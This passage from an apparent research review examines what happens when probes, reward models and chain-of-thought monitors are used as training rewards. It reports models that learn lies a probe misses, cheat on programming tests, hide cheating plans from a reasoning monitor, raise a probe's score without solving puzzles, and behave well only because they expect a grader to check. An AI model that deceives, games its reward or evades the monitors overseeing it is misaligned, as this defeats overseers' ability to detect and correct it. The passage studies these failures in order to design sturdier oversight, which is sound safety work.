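| Preference pairs from 1 probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preference pairs from 10 probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Supervised, gradient through 1 probe | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
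| Supervised, gradients through 10 probes | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Before training, 22% or 23% of responses were toxic. Preference training on probe scores reduced this by about a third, and toxicity remained easy to detect. In the supervised experiment, toxicity rose with or without the probe penalty. The rates with and without the penalty differed by only three percentage points on 100 test prompts, where chance alone could easily produce a difference of about seven. Even the reduction from preference training is uncertain, because each method had only one run.

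Wehner and Fritz were surprised that toxicity was harder to detect after training with the text classifier than after training with probes. They suggest that preference training on probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probes use. A simpler possibility is that the text classifier became less reliable. It was used both to choose the training pairs and to label toxicity for testing the probes. If the model had learned to fool it, some of those labels would be wrong, and even a good probe would score poorly. The low AUROC is consistent with either explanation.

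The supervised results may also understate the damage to the original probes. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks responses, so it stays the same if all readings fall by an equal amount, but an operator who kept the old threshold would miss more toxic responses. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Their study shows that a probe can remain useful after preference training, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to the missing gradient alone.

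### The two routes side by side

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, made a more direct comparison. They used reinforcement learning to discourage reward hacking, either letting gradients flow through the probe's score or blocking them. When gradients flowed through the score, the original probe became substantially worse at detecting cheating, even when training had suppressed the cheating. A new linear probe restored detection in this case. With gradients blocked, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

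This is good evidence that blocking the gradient protects a probe, though Wong and colleagues show that the protection can fail. Probes have also kept working after training that used a frozen copy for the reward. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) reports that the original probe still separated the two kinds of reasoning it was built to distinguish, with an AUROC of 1.000. Goodfire could use its reward probes on the trained model to choose among answers. In all four studies, a model could also earn reward through good behavior.

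The table below combines these results with the gradient experiments described earlier. Only the two reward-hacking rows from Fel and colleagues' comparison isolate the effect of the gradient, because the other rows also differ in model, task and training strength.

| Experiment | What changed | Detectors that held | How far evasion spread | Did a refitted probe recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward or preference only** | | | | |
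| Harmful answers, averaging probe | Mostly text, partly activations | Attention and max-pooled probes | Other averaging probes and layers | Not reported |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Triggered answers evaded the probe | Original probe, on prompts without the trigger | New probes fitted without triggered answers | Improved with triggered examples |
| Cheating on programming tests | Text first, then activations | Probes at distant layers saw no similar shift | A nearby layer | Not reported |
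| Toxicity, preference pairs | Fewer toxic responses | Original and held-out probes | No clear evasion | Yes |
| Reward hacking, gradient blocked | Less cheating | Original probe, largely | Little evasion | Little need |
| **Gradient through the probe** | | | | |
| Reward hacking, gradient allowed | Less cheating, changed activations | Refitted linear probe | Original probe affected | Yes |
| Toxicity, supervised training | Activations, slightly | Original and held-out probes, mostly | Slight losses on held-out probes | Yes |
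| Harmful answers, embedding suffix | Activations on the same text | No probe held consistently | Other kinds of probe | On past attacks, but not new ones |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Activations | One anomaly detector did better than the rest | New linear and neural-network probes | No, without triggered examples |
| Harmful answers, frozen probe | Activations, while the harm continued | New linear probe | Not reported | Yes |
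| Toy network with a value to hide | Activations | Linear probes at later layers | New linear probes at the same layer | No |

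## One scorer used for gradients, reward training and best-of-n

Several research groups have compared the routes by keeping one scorer fixed and changing only how they used it. Their scorers are mostly reward models, which rate how good an output is, so here a high score is desirable. The equivalent of evasion is a low-quality output that gets a high score, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimization.

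### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes with more optimization against an imperfect scorer. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labeled as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

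Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. For both, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, even though the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

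The square root arises because, if quality follows a bell curve, the best of n draws is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n. A perfect scorer would therefore give a gain proportional to d.

An imperfect scorer improves quality less than a perfect one would, partly because of random error. If a proxy score is quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of quality on average. But normally distributed noise can't make quality fall. When quality does fall, Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

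The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The exact difference between the two formulas is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well.

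Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimization. The size of the model being optimized mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues did not think these models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

The formula also suggests why refitting a scorer helps. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

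k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The new term, βd log k, is the predicted benefit of refitting. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. The harmfulness experiments are consistent with it, since a probe refitted at every step reduced harmful answers and a frozen one did not.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimization

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold score.

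One reason is that a model can change in ways that don't affect quality. Suppose an answer has 20 places where the original model picks one of two equally good synonyms at random. If training settles on one synonym in each place, the KL divergence rises by 20 × log 2, or about 13.9, but the answers are no better or worse. Best-of-60,000 has a divergence of only about 10. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change may greatly alter behavior while adding little KL divergence.

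The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first had the lower gold score for a given proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak. So best-of-n did not get consistently better quality out of the same scorer. It is safer mainly because it becomes impractical before it can do much damage. If the gold score peaks at a KL of 4, reaching that peak takes about 150 samples per prompt. By the fitted curve, losing the whole gain would take a KL of 16, or about 24 million samples per prompt, whereas reinforcement learning can lose its gain just by training for longer.

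A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Reward hacking without any training

Best-of-n can still go wrong at sample sizes that people use. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In one test, they made the proxy wrong only for the 5% of answers it scored highest, so that among those answers a higher score meant lower quality. With 50 samples, there is a 92% chance that at least one falls in that 5%, and best-of-n then always picks from it. At around 50 samples, a softer selection rule, which sometimes picks lower-scoring answers, began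 to deliver about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. A developer who has true scores for a sample of answers can therefore find the best n by looking for a single peak. In some cases, selecting by the proxy lowers true quality from the start, so the best choice is not to select at all.

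Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how large the damage can be. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, and it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that the average error on the selected answers is at most

ε√n

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the scorer is perfect except that it gives 1 to a worthless answer that turns up on average once in 10,000 samples. Then ε is 0.01. With 16 samples, the average error is at most 0.04. With 10,000 samples, the bound is 1, the largest possible error, and the worthless answer is among the samples 63% of the time.

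The quality of the scorer made a large difference in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer grade-school math problems, and used four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers, with error margins of about one point.

| Scorer | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
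|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimistic selection is Huang and colleagues' own method. It makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, whereas under the KL-penalized optimum the likelihood increases exponentially with the score. The slower increase limits how much the method can favor a rare answer with a mistakenly high score. Its advantage with the weak scorers comes partly from tuning, because the researchers tuned its main setting but kept n at 8,192. With OASST, best-of-n improved accuracy at first and became harmful only as n grew.

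Sriraman and Block reply that the case against best-of-n depends on the measure of success. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal if the goal is to win as many pairwise comparisons as possible. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a pessimistic method for a single scorer, cites earlier evidence that ensembles of scorers reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

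### How much optimization a scorer can support

A scorer trained on more data can withstand more selection, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data and K is the KL divergence allowed. In their simplified model, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the scorer knows nothing about any others. No optimizer can then do better than finding the best of those 2M, however much KL it uses.

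To test this, they repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gold score closely followed √log M, which increases by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxies, though, plain log M fitted about as well.

The same law held for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. For the latter, the researchers reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by the exponential formula for the KL-penalized optimum, rather than training a policy. Unlike real training, this procedure can't produce an answer outside the sample, and its KL divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9.

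A theoretical result from Khalaf and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If the number of samples in best-of-n is itself drawn at random from a suitable distribution, best-of-n can match the KL-penalized optimum's average proxy score with at most 0.007 more KL, provided that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. So for a fixed scorer that reads only text, filtering and ideal reward training offer almost the same trade-off between score and KL. The large differences arise when training moves the model further from its original distribution than sampling can.

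### One correctness probe as a selector and as a reward

A Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), shows how large those differences can be for a probe. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the Countdown puzzle. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and a program can check the answer exactly.

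After 100 steps of reinforcement learning with this checker as the reward, the model solved about 55% of held-out puzzles. Yeung and Ramaswamy then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the model's reasoning. The probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles on which the probe was most confident, it was right 98% of the time.

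They also used the same probe as the only reward for further training, starting from the same model. For about 30 steps, accuracy changed little. Then the model began raising the probe's score without solving puzzles. By the end, the average probe score was 0.99 and accuracy during training had dropped 25 points, from 57.2% to 32.1%. On a later test that counted only the first answer in each attempt, the drop was 31 points.

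A second run, starting from the model before any reinforcement learning, failed almost immediately. The model came to rely on phrases such as "let me analyze this step by step." Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. Yeung and Ramaswamy checked attempts for seven markers of this style. In the model trained with the checker, 15% of attempts had at least three markers, and attempts with more markers were more often correct. After training on the probe, every attempt had at least three, and the correlation with correctness almost vanished.

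In the checker-trained model, about 5% of attempts were wrong and had at least three markers. The chance that 16 attempts at a puzzle include at least one of these is at most about 55%, so best-of-16 could have raised their share from 5% to about 55%. Accuracy went up instead, so the probe must usually have ranked right answers above these wrong ones, and their rarity alone doesn't explain why selection worked. The probe failed when training produced attempts unlike those it had learned from, which is also Gao and colleagues' main explanation for falling gold scores.

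### Keeping the checker in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two designs that used the probe in training but kept the checker. In one, they multiplied the checker's reward by the probe's score. The checker gave 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer could never earn more than 0.1, however high its probe score. In the other, the model made eight attempts at each puzzle, and only the four with the highest probe scores contributed to training, with their reward coming from the checker alone.

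| Use of the probe | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Select the best of 16 attempts | One attempt by the same model | 67.0%, up from 54.9% |
| Sole reward, starting from the checker-trained model | The same model before this training | 32.1%, down from 57.2% |
| Sole reward, starting from the earlier model | The same model before this training | 7.3%, down from 29.0% |
| Multiply the checker's reward | Training on the checker alone | 61.1%, against 58.3% |
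| Choose which attempts to learn from | Training on the checker alone | 59.8%, against 58.3% |

Neither design collapsed, but their small gains in accuracy were not statistically significant when the researchers counted each puzzle once. Choosing attempts with the probe changed the model's style, cutting the average number of answers per attempt from 1.83 to 0.91. A third design would use the probe only to estimate how well the model usually does on a puzzle. In theory this would leave the goal of training unchanged, but Yeung and Ramaswamy did not test this design.

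They summarize the pattern by saying that the less "gradient access" the model gets to the probe, the better the outcome. In all of their designs, the probe supplied only numbers or rankings and no gradient passed through it, so the phrase doesn't mean gradient access to a detector's score. The project therefore compares filtering with reward training and does not test whether backpropagating through the probe would have been better or worse.

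Another limit is that the reward training used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The probe also worked as a selector on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising accuracy by 8.6 points, but the researchers did not use it as a reward there. Larger models might raise the probe's score in subtler ways, or might more easily learn to solve the puzzle instead. The training results also come from one puzzle and one run per design.

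The project also tested whether training had changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model. Before training on the probe, pushing activations along this direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. Afterward, accuracy was 8 points higher than with the random push at one strength, but 5 points lower at twice that strength. Each test used about 100 cases, so chance could easily explain both differences.

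### Gradients through an image scorer

Image generators allow a comparison of gradients, reward training and best-of-n with the same scorer, which finished text does not. A diffusion model gradually turns random noise into a picture, often in 50 steps. For any given noise, the picture depends smoothly on the model's weights, so if the scorer is a neural network, software can differentiate the picture's score with respect to every weight.

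*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind called DRaFT and compared it with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses only the scores. Both methods trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw animals that would get high scores from a model trained to rate beauty from 1 to 10. DRaFT increased the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach an average of 7.4.

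Because the scorer reads only the finished picture, the full gradient through the sampling process and the score-function estimate have the same average. This isn't true of reward training on a probe that reads the live model, which leaves out a term of the full gradient. The image results therefore show the effect of giving an optimizer the same information with less noise, but they can't show whether reward training protects a probe from changes in activations.

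In a simplified example, estimating a slope from scores alone can be much noisier than differentiating the score. Suppose each of an image's 150,528 values is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. Raising the mean of one value by 1 raises the average score by 1, so the slope is 1. Differentiating the score gives this slope exactly from a single image. The score-function estimate, which multiplies the score by that value's noise, also averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 388. Reducing that standard deviation to 1 would require averaging over about 150,000 images.

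Clark and colleagues found that backpropagating through all 50 steps could make gradients explode, and that using only the last step was the most compute-efficient. Gradient methods can also work with scorers that aren't differentiable. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes LaSRO, which trains a differentiable substitute for the scorer, much as GradEscape did for text detectors. LaSRO did better than reinforcement learning baselines, including DDPO, on a generator that needs only two steps.

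### Lost variety and visible artifacts

The faster method also over-optimizes sooner. In Clark and colleagues' beauty experiment, the images improved at first but eventually became nearly identical. The researchers take this as a sign that the scorer is flawed. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that any method that only maximizes the average score will lose variety, with or without gradients.

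The second explanation is right about variety. Suppose an accurate scorer gives one good picture of a cat 8.0 and another 8.1. Maximizing the average score means always drawing the second. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the odds of drawing the second rather than the first would rise by a factor of only 1.65, and the model would still draw both. But if the one picture that remains is ugly or doesn't match the prompt, the problem is in the scorer.

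Reinforcement learning for images has improved a great deal since DDPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO, which applies the GRPO algorithm to image generators, raised accuracy on the GenEval benchmark from 63% to 95%. The survey also describes image scorers as especially prone to reward hacking, in which scores rise while the pictures look worse.

Comparing methods at equal scores separates this damage from differences in speed. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared Flow-GRPO in this way with a less noisy reinforcement learning method, using the same scorers. Flow-GRPO's pictures drifted further in style before reaching a given score, and later in training they developed grid-like artifacts that came and went. The other method's pictures never had these artifacts. The paper attributes the drift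 in style to Flow-GRPO's noisy updates, which make many random changes to the model.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026), which treats several gradient-based and gradient-free methods within one framework, likewise found no sign that its more efficient versions got their higher scores through extra reward hacking. So although a noisy optimizer may take longer to find a scorer's weaknesses during reward training, the noise can also damage parts of the model unrelated to the score.

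## When a detector in the reward improves behavior and when it teaches evasion

Gupta and Jenner rewarded their models for harmful answers, so evading the probe was the only way to earn a high reward. More often, developers want a detector to discourage a shortcut on a task the model could also do honestly. For example, a coding model can pass its tests by writing a correct program or by tampering with the tests. A penalty for tampering may lead it to write better programs, or to tamper in ways the detector misses.

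### When cheating still pays

Suppose a program that passes its tests earns 1 point and every flag costs λ points. An honest attempt passes with probability q, and the detector wrongly flags it with probability f. A program that cheats always passes, and the detector catches it with probability r. The average rewards are

Honest attempt: q − λf

Cheating: 1 − λr

Honest work earns more reward when q is greater than 1 − λ(r − f). If λ is 1 and the detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds of program, the model has to solve more than 20% of the problems for honest work to earn more. If the detector is right only 70% of the time, the model has to solve more than 60%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold back to 20%.

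A large enough penalty therefore seems to solve the problem unless the detector always misses one particular kind of cheating, in which case no penalty is large enough, as in the earlier worked example.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a similar comparison for AI agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches a safety violation. Baum argues that when violations still earn more reward on average, training favors treating safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of as evidence of what the developers want. More training can then make the agent better at evasion and so less safe. Baum thinks a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the underlying problem. This argument about incentives doesn't show how quickly a real training run would find the violations that earn more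 reward.

### Penalties on a programming task

An earlier study of the programming task that Wong and colleagues used had the same model, Qwen3-4B, work on medium and hard problems. Before training, the model overwrote the tests or tried to on 0.09% of the problems. When trained with no detector, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps and ended up cheating on 79% of test problems.

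The researchers then added a penalty equal to the reward for passing, so a flagged cheat earned nothing. They ran each version three times. With a monitor that was always right, cheating stayed near zero. With a monitor that was randomly wrong 10% of the time, one of the three runs learned to cheat. With a probe trained on the original model's activations, no run learned to cheat or produced more than three cheating answers, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training.

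A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether penalties based on it will reduce cheating, because accuracy combines missed cheating with false alarms. A language model used as a judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating, and penalties based on its verdicts also held cheating down. However, its many false alarms caused the model being trained to learn much less about programming.

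By the calculation above, cheating should still have earned more reward than honest work on the harder problems in some of these runs. It probably failed to spread because it was rare at the start and the runs lasted only 200 steps, so the successes are weaker evidence about longer runs. In one run that failed, the researchers found the pattern the calculation predicts. Most cheating answers lost points, but their average reward was still higher than the average for all answers, so training reinforced cheating.

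The researchers also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. This was less effective, and the model learned to cheat in one of three runs with the probe and two of three with the judge. Dropping an answer doesn't make cheating any less rewarding, and if the monitor drops many answers, the few cheats it misses have more influence on the next update. Wong and colleagues later concluded that monitors that give the model more information during training suppress cheating better, but models also evade them more often.

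Wong and colleagues also report that adding easier problems can reduce cheating. This fits the calculation, since a model that can solve more problems has less to gain from the loophole. They used what they had learned to design monitors for two other tasks, which tested for flattery in medical conversations and invented facts in biographies. The models misbehaved 70% to 100% of the time with simple monitors, compared with 0% in every run with the improved ones.

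### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case where honest answers receive some reward but successful lies receive more. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful answer and one lie. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks its AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the lie denies it.

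A linear probe on the activations of the original Llama 3.1 8B model flagged suspected lies. Cundy and Gleave then labeled which answer was better, counting a truthful answer as worth 1 point, a lie that the probe missed as 2 and a lie that it caught as −1. These scores represent human raters who prefer a pleasant lie to the truth unless a flag from the probe prompts them to check it.

They used these labels in two kinds of training. In DPO, the model learned directly from the fixed pairs. In GRPO, it wrote eight answers of its own to each question, and a reward model trained on the same labels scored them. These are some of the results:

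| Training | Detector's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly with the share of lies the probe caught. Below about 70%, the models lied in most of their answers, and the probe used in training missed nearly all of these lies. Above 90%, the models were mostly honest.

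If the models had been unable to predict which lies the probe would catch, a lie would have earned 2 − 3r points on average, where r is the probe's recall. That is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever r is above one third. With recall at 57%, lying at random would have earned less than telling the truth, so the models had learned to tell the kind of lie that the probe missed. The probe read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so they did this entirely through their wording, and freezing the copy did not prevent it.

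### Exploration, drift and the number of missed lies

The DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall, and the rate rose gradually as the probe got worse. With 82% recall, the lie was labeled as the preferred answer in roughly a fifth of pairs, so a model that lied 15% of the time may only have learned the raters' average preference. Cundy and Gleave think DPO led to less evasion because the model never tried its own answers. GRPO lets a model explore and scores each attempt separately.

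DPO does not always prevent evasion. Nicks and colleagues used it to train models that evaded text detectors. They built the preference pairs from the model's own writing, and neither text in a pair offered an honest way to pass the detector. The protection against evasion in Cundy and Gleave's study more likely came from the fixed pairs, each of which included a truthful answer, than from the DPO loss.

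The weight of the KL penalty, β, also mattered for GRPO. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and this rate fell toward zero as β increased. With a probe that caught 91%, β made much less difference. The evasions became crude at very low values. At a β of 0.001, every answer followed one template, opening with a note about responding with caution and then giving vague "initial reports."

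The honest GRPO models were far from the best policy for their reward. At the usual β of 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability under the best policy by exp(10), or about 22,000. If only one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers was a lie that the probe missed, and the reward model had learned the labels perfectly, about 96% of the best policy's answers would be lies.

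Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the training data, which contained too few missed lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common. At 95% recall, the dataset contains about 3,000 missed lies, compared with about 27,000 at 57%. A second reward model, trained directly on whether the probe had caught each lie, led to lying at higher recall than the first did. The number of missed lies may therefore matter as well as the rate, and a developer who collects ten times as much data with the same detector could lose the protection. Larger models may also need fewer examples, though Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

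Lowering the probe's threshold raises its recall but also causes more false alarms. In the main experiments, a false alarm did not lower the model's reward, because the raters checked the answer and found it truthful. In a preliminary variant with no such check, every flagged answer lost points, and lying became more common again when recall rose above 90%. False alarms gave the model more information about what the probe reacts to, and honest answers no longer reliably earned their point.

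The evasion also went no further than the training threshold required. Most lies from the GRPO model trained at 57% recall scored below that threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitors out of training for this kind of check.

### Probe rewards against hallucination

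Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, on a task where fooling the detector brought no extra reward. Probes found factual claims in the model's answers and flagged the doubtful ones. The model then wrote a correction or retraction in the middle of its answer, and two more probes graded it. These grades were the reward, so a wrong correction that fooled the probes got the same reward as a right one.

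On 999 test prompts, the whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%. About 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from corrections early in an answer, which made later errors less likely, and the corrections themselves contributed 12.5. Hallucinations fell by about 31% when Goodfire gave the untrained model the same monitoring and let it insert corrections, so only about half of the total reduction depends on training. Some of that half comes from choosing the best of 32 corrections.

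A probe is attractive here because it is cheap. Training ran for about 360 steps and cost about $2,500. A language model that checked claims by searching the web would have used up that budget in three to five steps.

Goodfire concludes that changing behavior was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The experiment can't really show this, because the probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, so changing the representations would not have increased the reward. It is better evidence that a probe can still work on a trained model when training doesn't reward the model for changing its activations. Text-level evasion was still possible, as Cundy and Gleave's results show, but there was less to gain from it because it brought no bonus.

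### A monitor that reads the chain of thought

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported training models on programming tasks with a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward. The reward penalized plans to cheat, such as making the tests pass without writing the required function. With a moderate amount of training, the penalty made the models more capable and reduced cheating. With more training, the models still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down their plans, so the monitor's alarms fell much further than the cheating did.

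Other models have kept reasoning openly under similar pressure. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to predict whether a model will. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the text of the reasoning. The two conflict if no text can both earn the second part and accurately describe the thinking needed to earn the first. For example, a penalty for mentioning cheating conflicts with a task that rewards cheating, but a reward for writing everything in capital letters doesn't, because a model can still use capitals to describe a plan to cheat.

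A reward that favors logically sound reasoning steps can also support the task, because producing those steps helps the model reach the right answer.

The researchers tested this by training models on two tasks: tracking a series of coin flips and inserting a hidden flaw into a program. When the two parts of the reward conflicted, the reasoning became hard to monitor. In the coin task, for example, a penalty on length led the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was tracking. Without a conflict, the reasoning stayed readable. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier attempts to produce hidden reasoning failed.

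The same monitor can conflict with one task and not with another. A penalty for planning to cheat is harmless if nobody can cheat on the tests, but it becomes dangerous when the task has a loophole. Developers often don't know about their loopholes in advance.

Monitoring only the outputs reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained only to produce safe-looking outputs can also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. One cause is that the model generalizes from outputs to reasoning. The other is that each output depends on the text before it. If harmless-looking reasoning tends to come before outputs that pass the monitor, training reinforces both, since the score-function term raises the probability of everything in a rewarded sample. Baum similarly argues that rewards can favor reasoning that justifies a violation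 even if nobody grades the reasoning.

### How the conditions affect each other

These experiments suggest that a detector in the reward is more likely to improve behavior when honest work can earn the reward, the detector misses few cases, the model stays close to its starting point, and the model has little opportunity to explore.

A strong condition can make up for a weak one, at least for a while. In Cundy and Gleave's study, a strong KL penalty kept models honest when the probe was mediocre, but was hardly necessary when the probe was good.

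How much reward a model gets from honest work depends on the model as well as the task. A model that solves 5% of its problems has much more to gain from a loophole than it will later, when it solves 60%. Cheating can also return after it has stopped, particularly while honest attempts are rarely rewarded. Developers could start with easier problems and check the detector each time they make the problems harder.

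The last two conditions also limit what a model can learn. Developers use reinforcement learning largely because it lets a model explore, and training on a model's own answers usually gives better results than training on fixed pairs. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers use increasingly weak KL penalties for reasoning models. Developers of the largest models therefore have reasons to drop the restrictions that kept small models honest in these studies.

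### Models that learn to please the grader

A third outcome is that a model behaves well because it expects a detector to check. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that notices it could cheat on its tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and decides not to cheat. Meinke calls this reward-seeking: reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. A reward-seeking model may or may not hack its reward. In this example it does what its developers intended, but for the wrong reason.

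A held-out detector can't reveal the problem in such a case, because the behavior it checks really is good. The difference shows only when the model's beliefs about the grader change. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed those beliefs by writing two sets of fictional documents and training a copy of the same model on each. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used training instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because models may recognize such a prompt as a test.

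They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete a coding task. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

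The same trend appeared in the average over 14 coding tests, although its strength varied between tests. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the effect changed little during training, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

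Højmark and colleagues argue that this is hard to train away. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will do well on the new cases too. A better detector in the reward might then only teach the model more about what detectors catch.

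Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very rare start if training is varied enough.

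A simple calculation shows why variety might have this effect. Suppose training has 200 updates spread evenly over ten kinds of task, and each update multiplies the odds of any habit that helps with that task by 1.1. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets 20 of these increases, which multiply its odds by about 7, while a habit that helps with all ten gets 200, which multiply its odds by about 190 million. The general habit would overtake the specific one even if it started out ten million times rarer.

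It is not yet clear how common the effect is. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, or the o3 result may depend on something particular to that run.

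### What laboratories say about detectors in rewards

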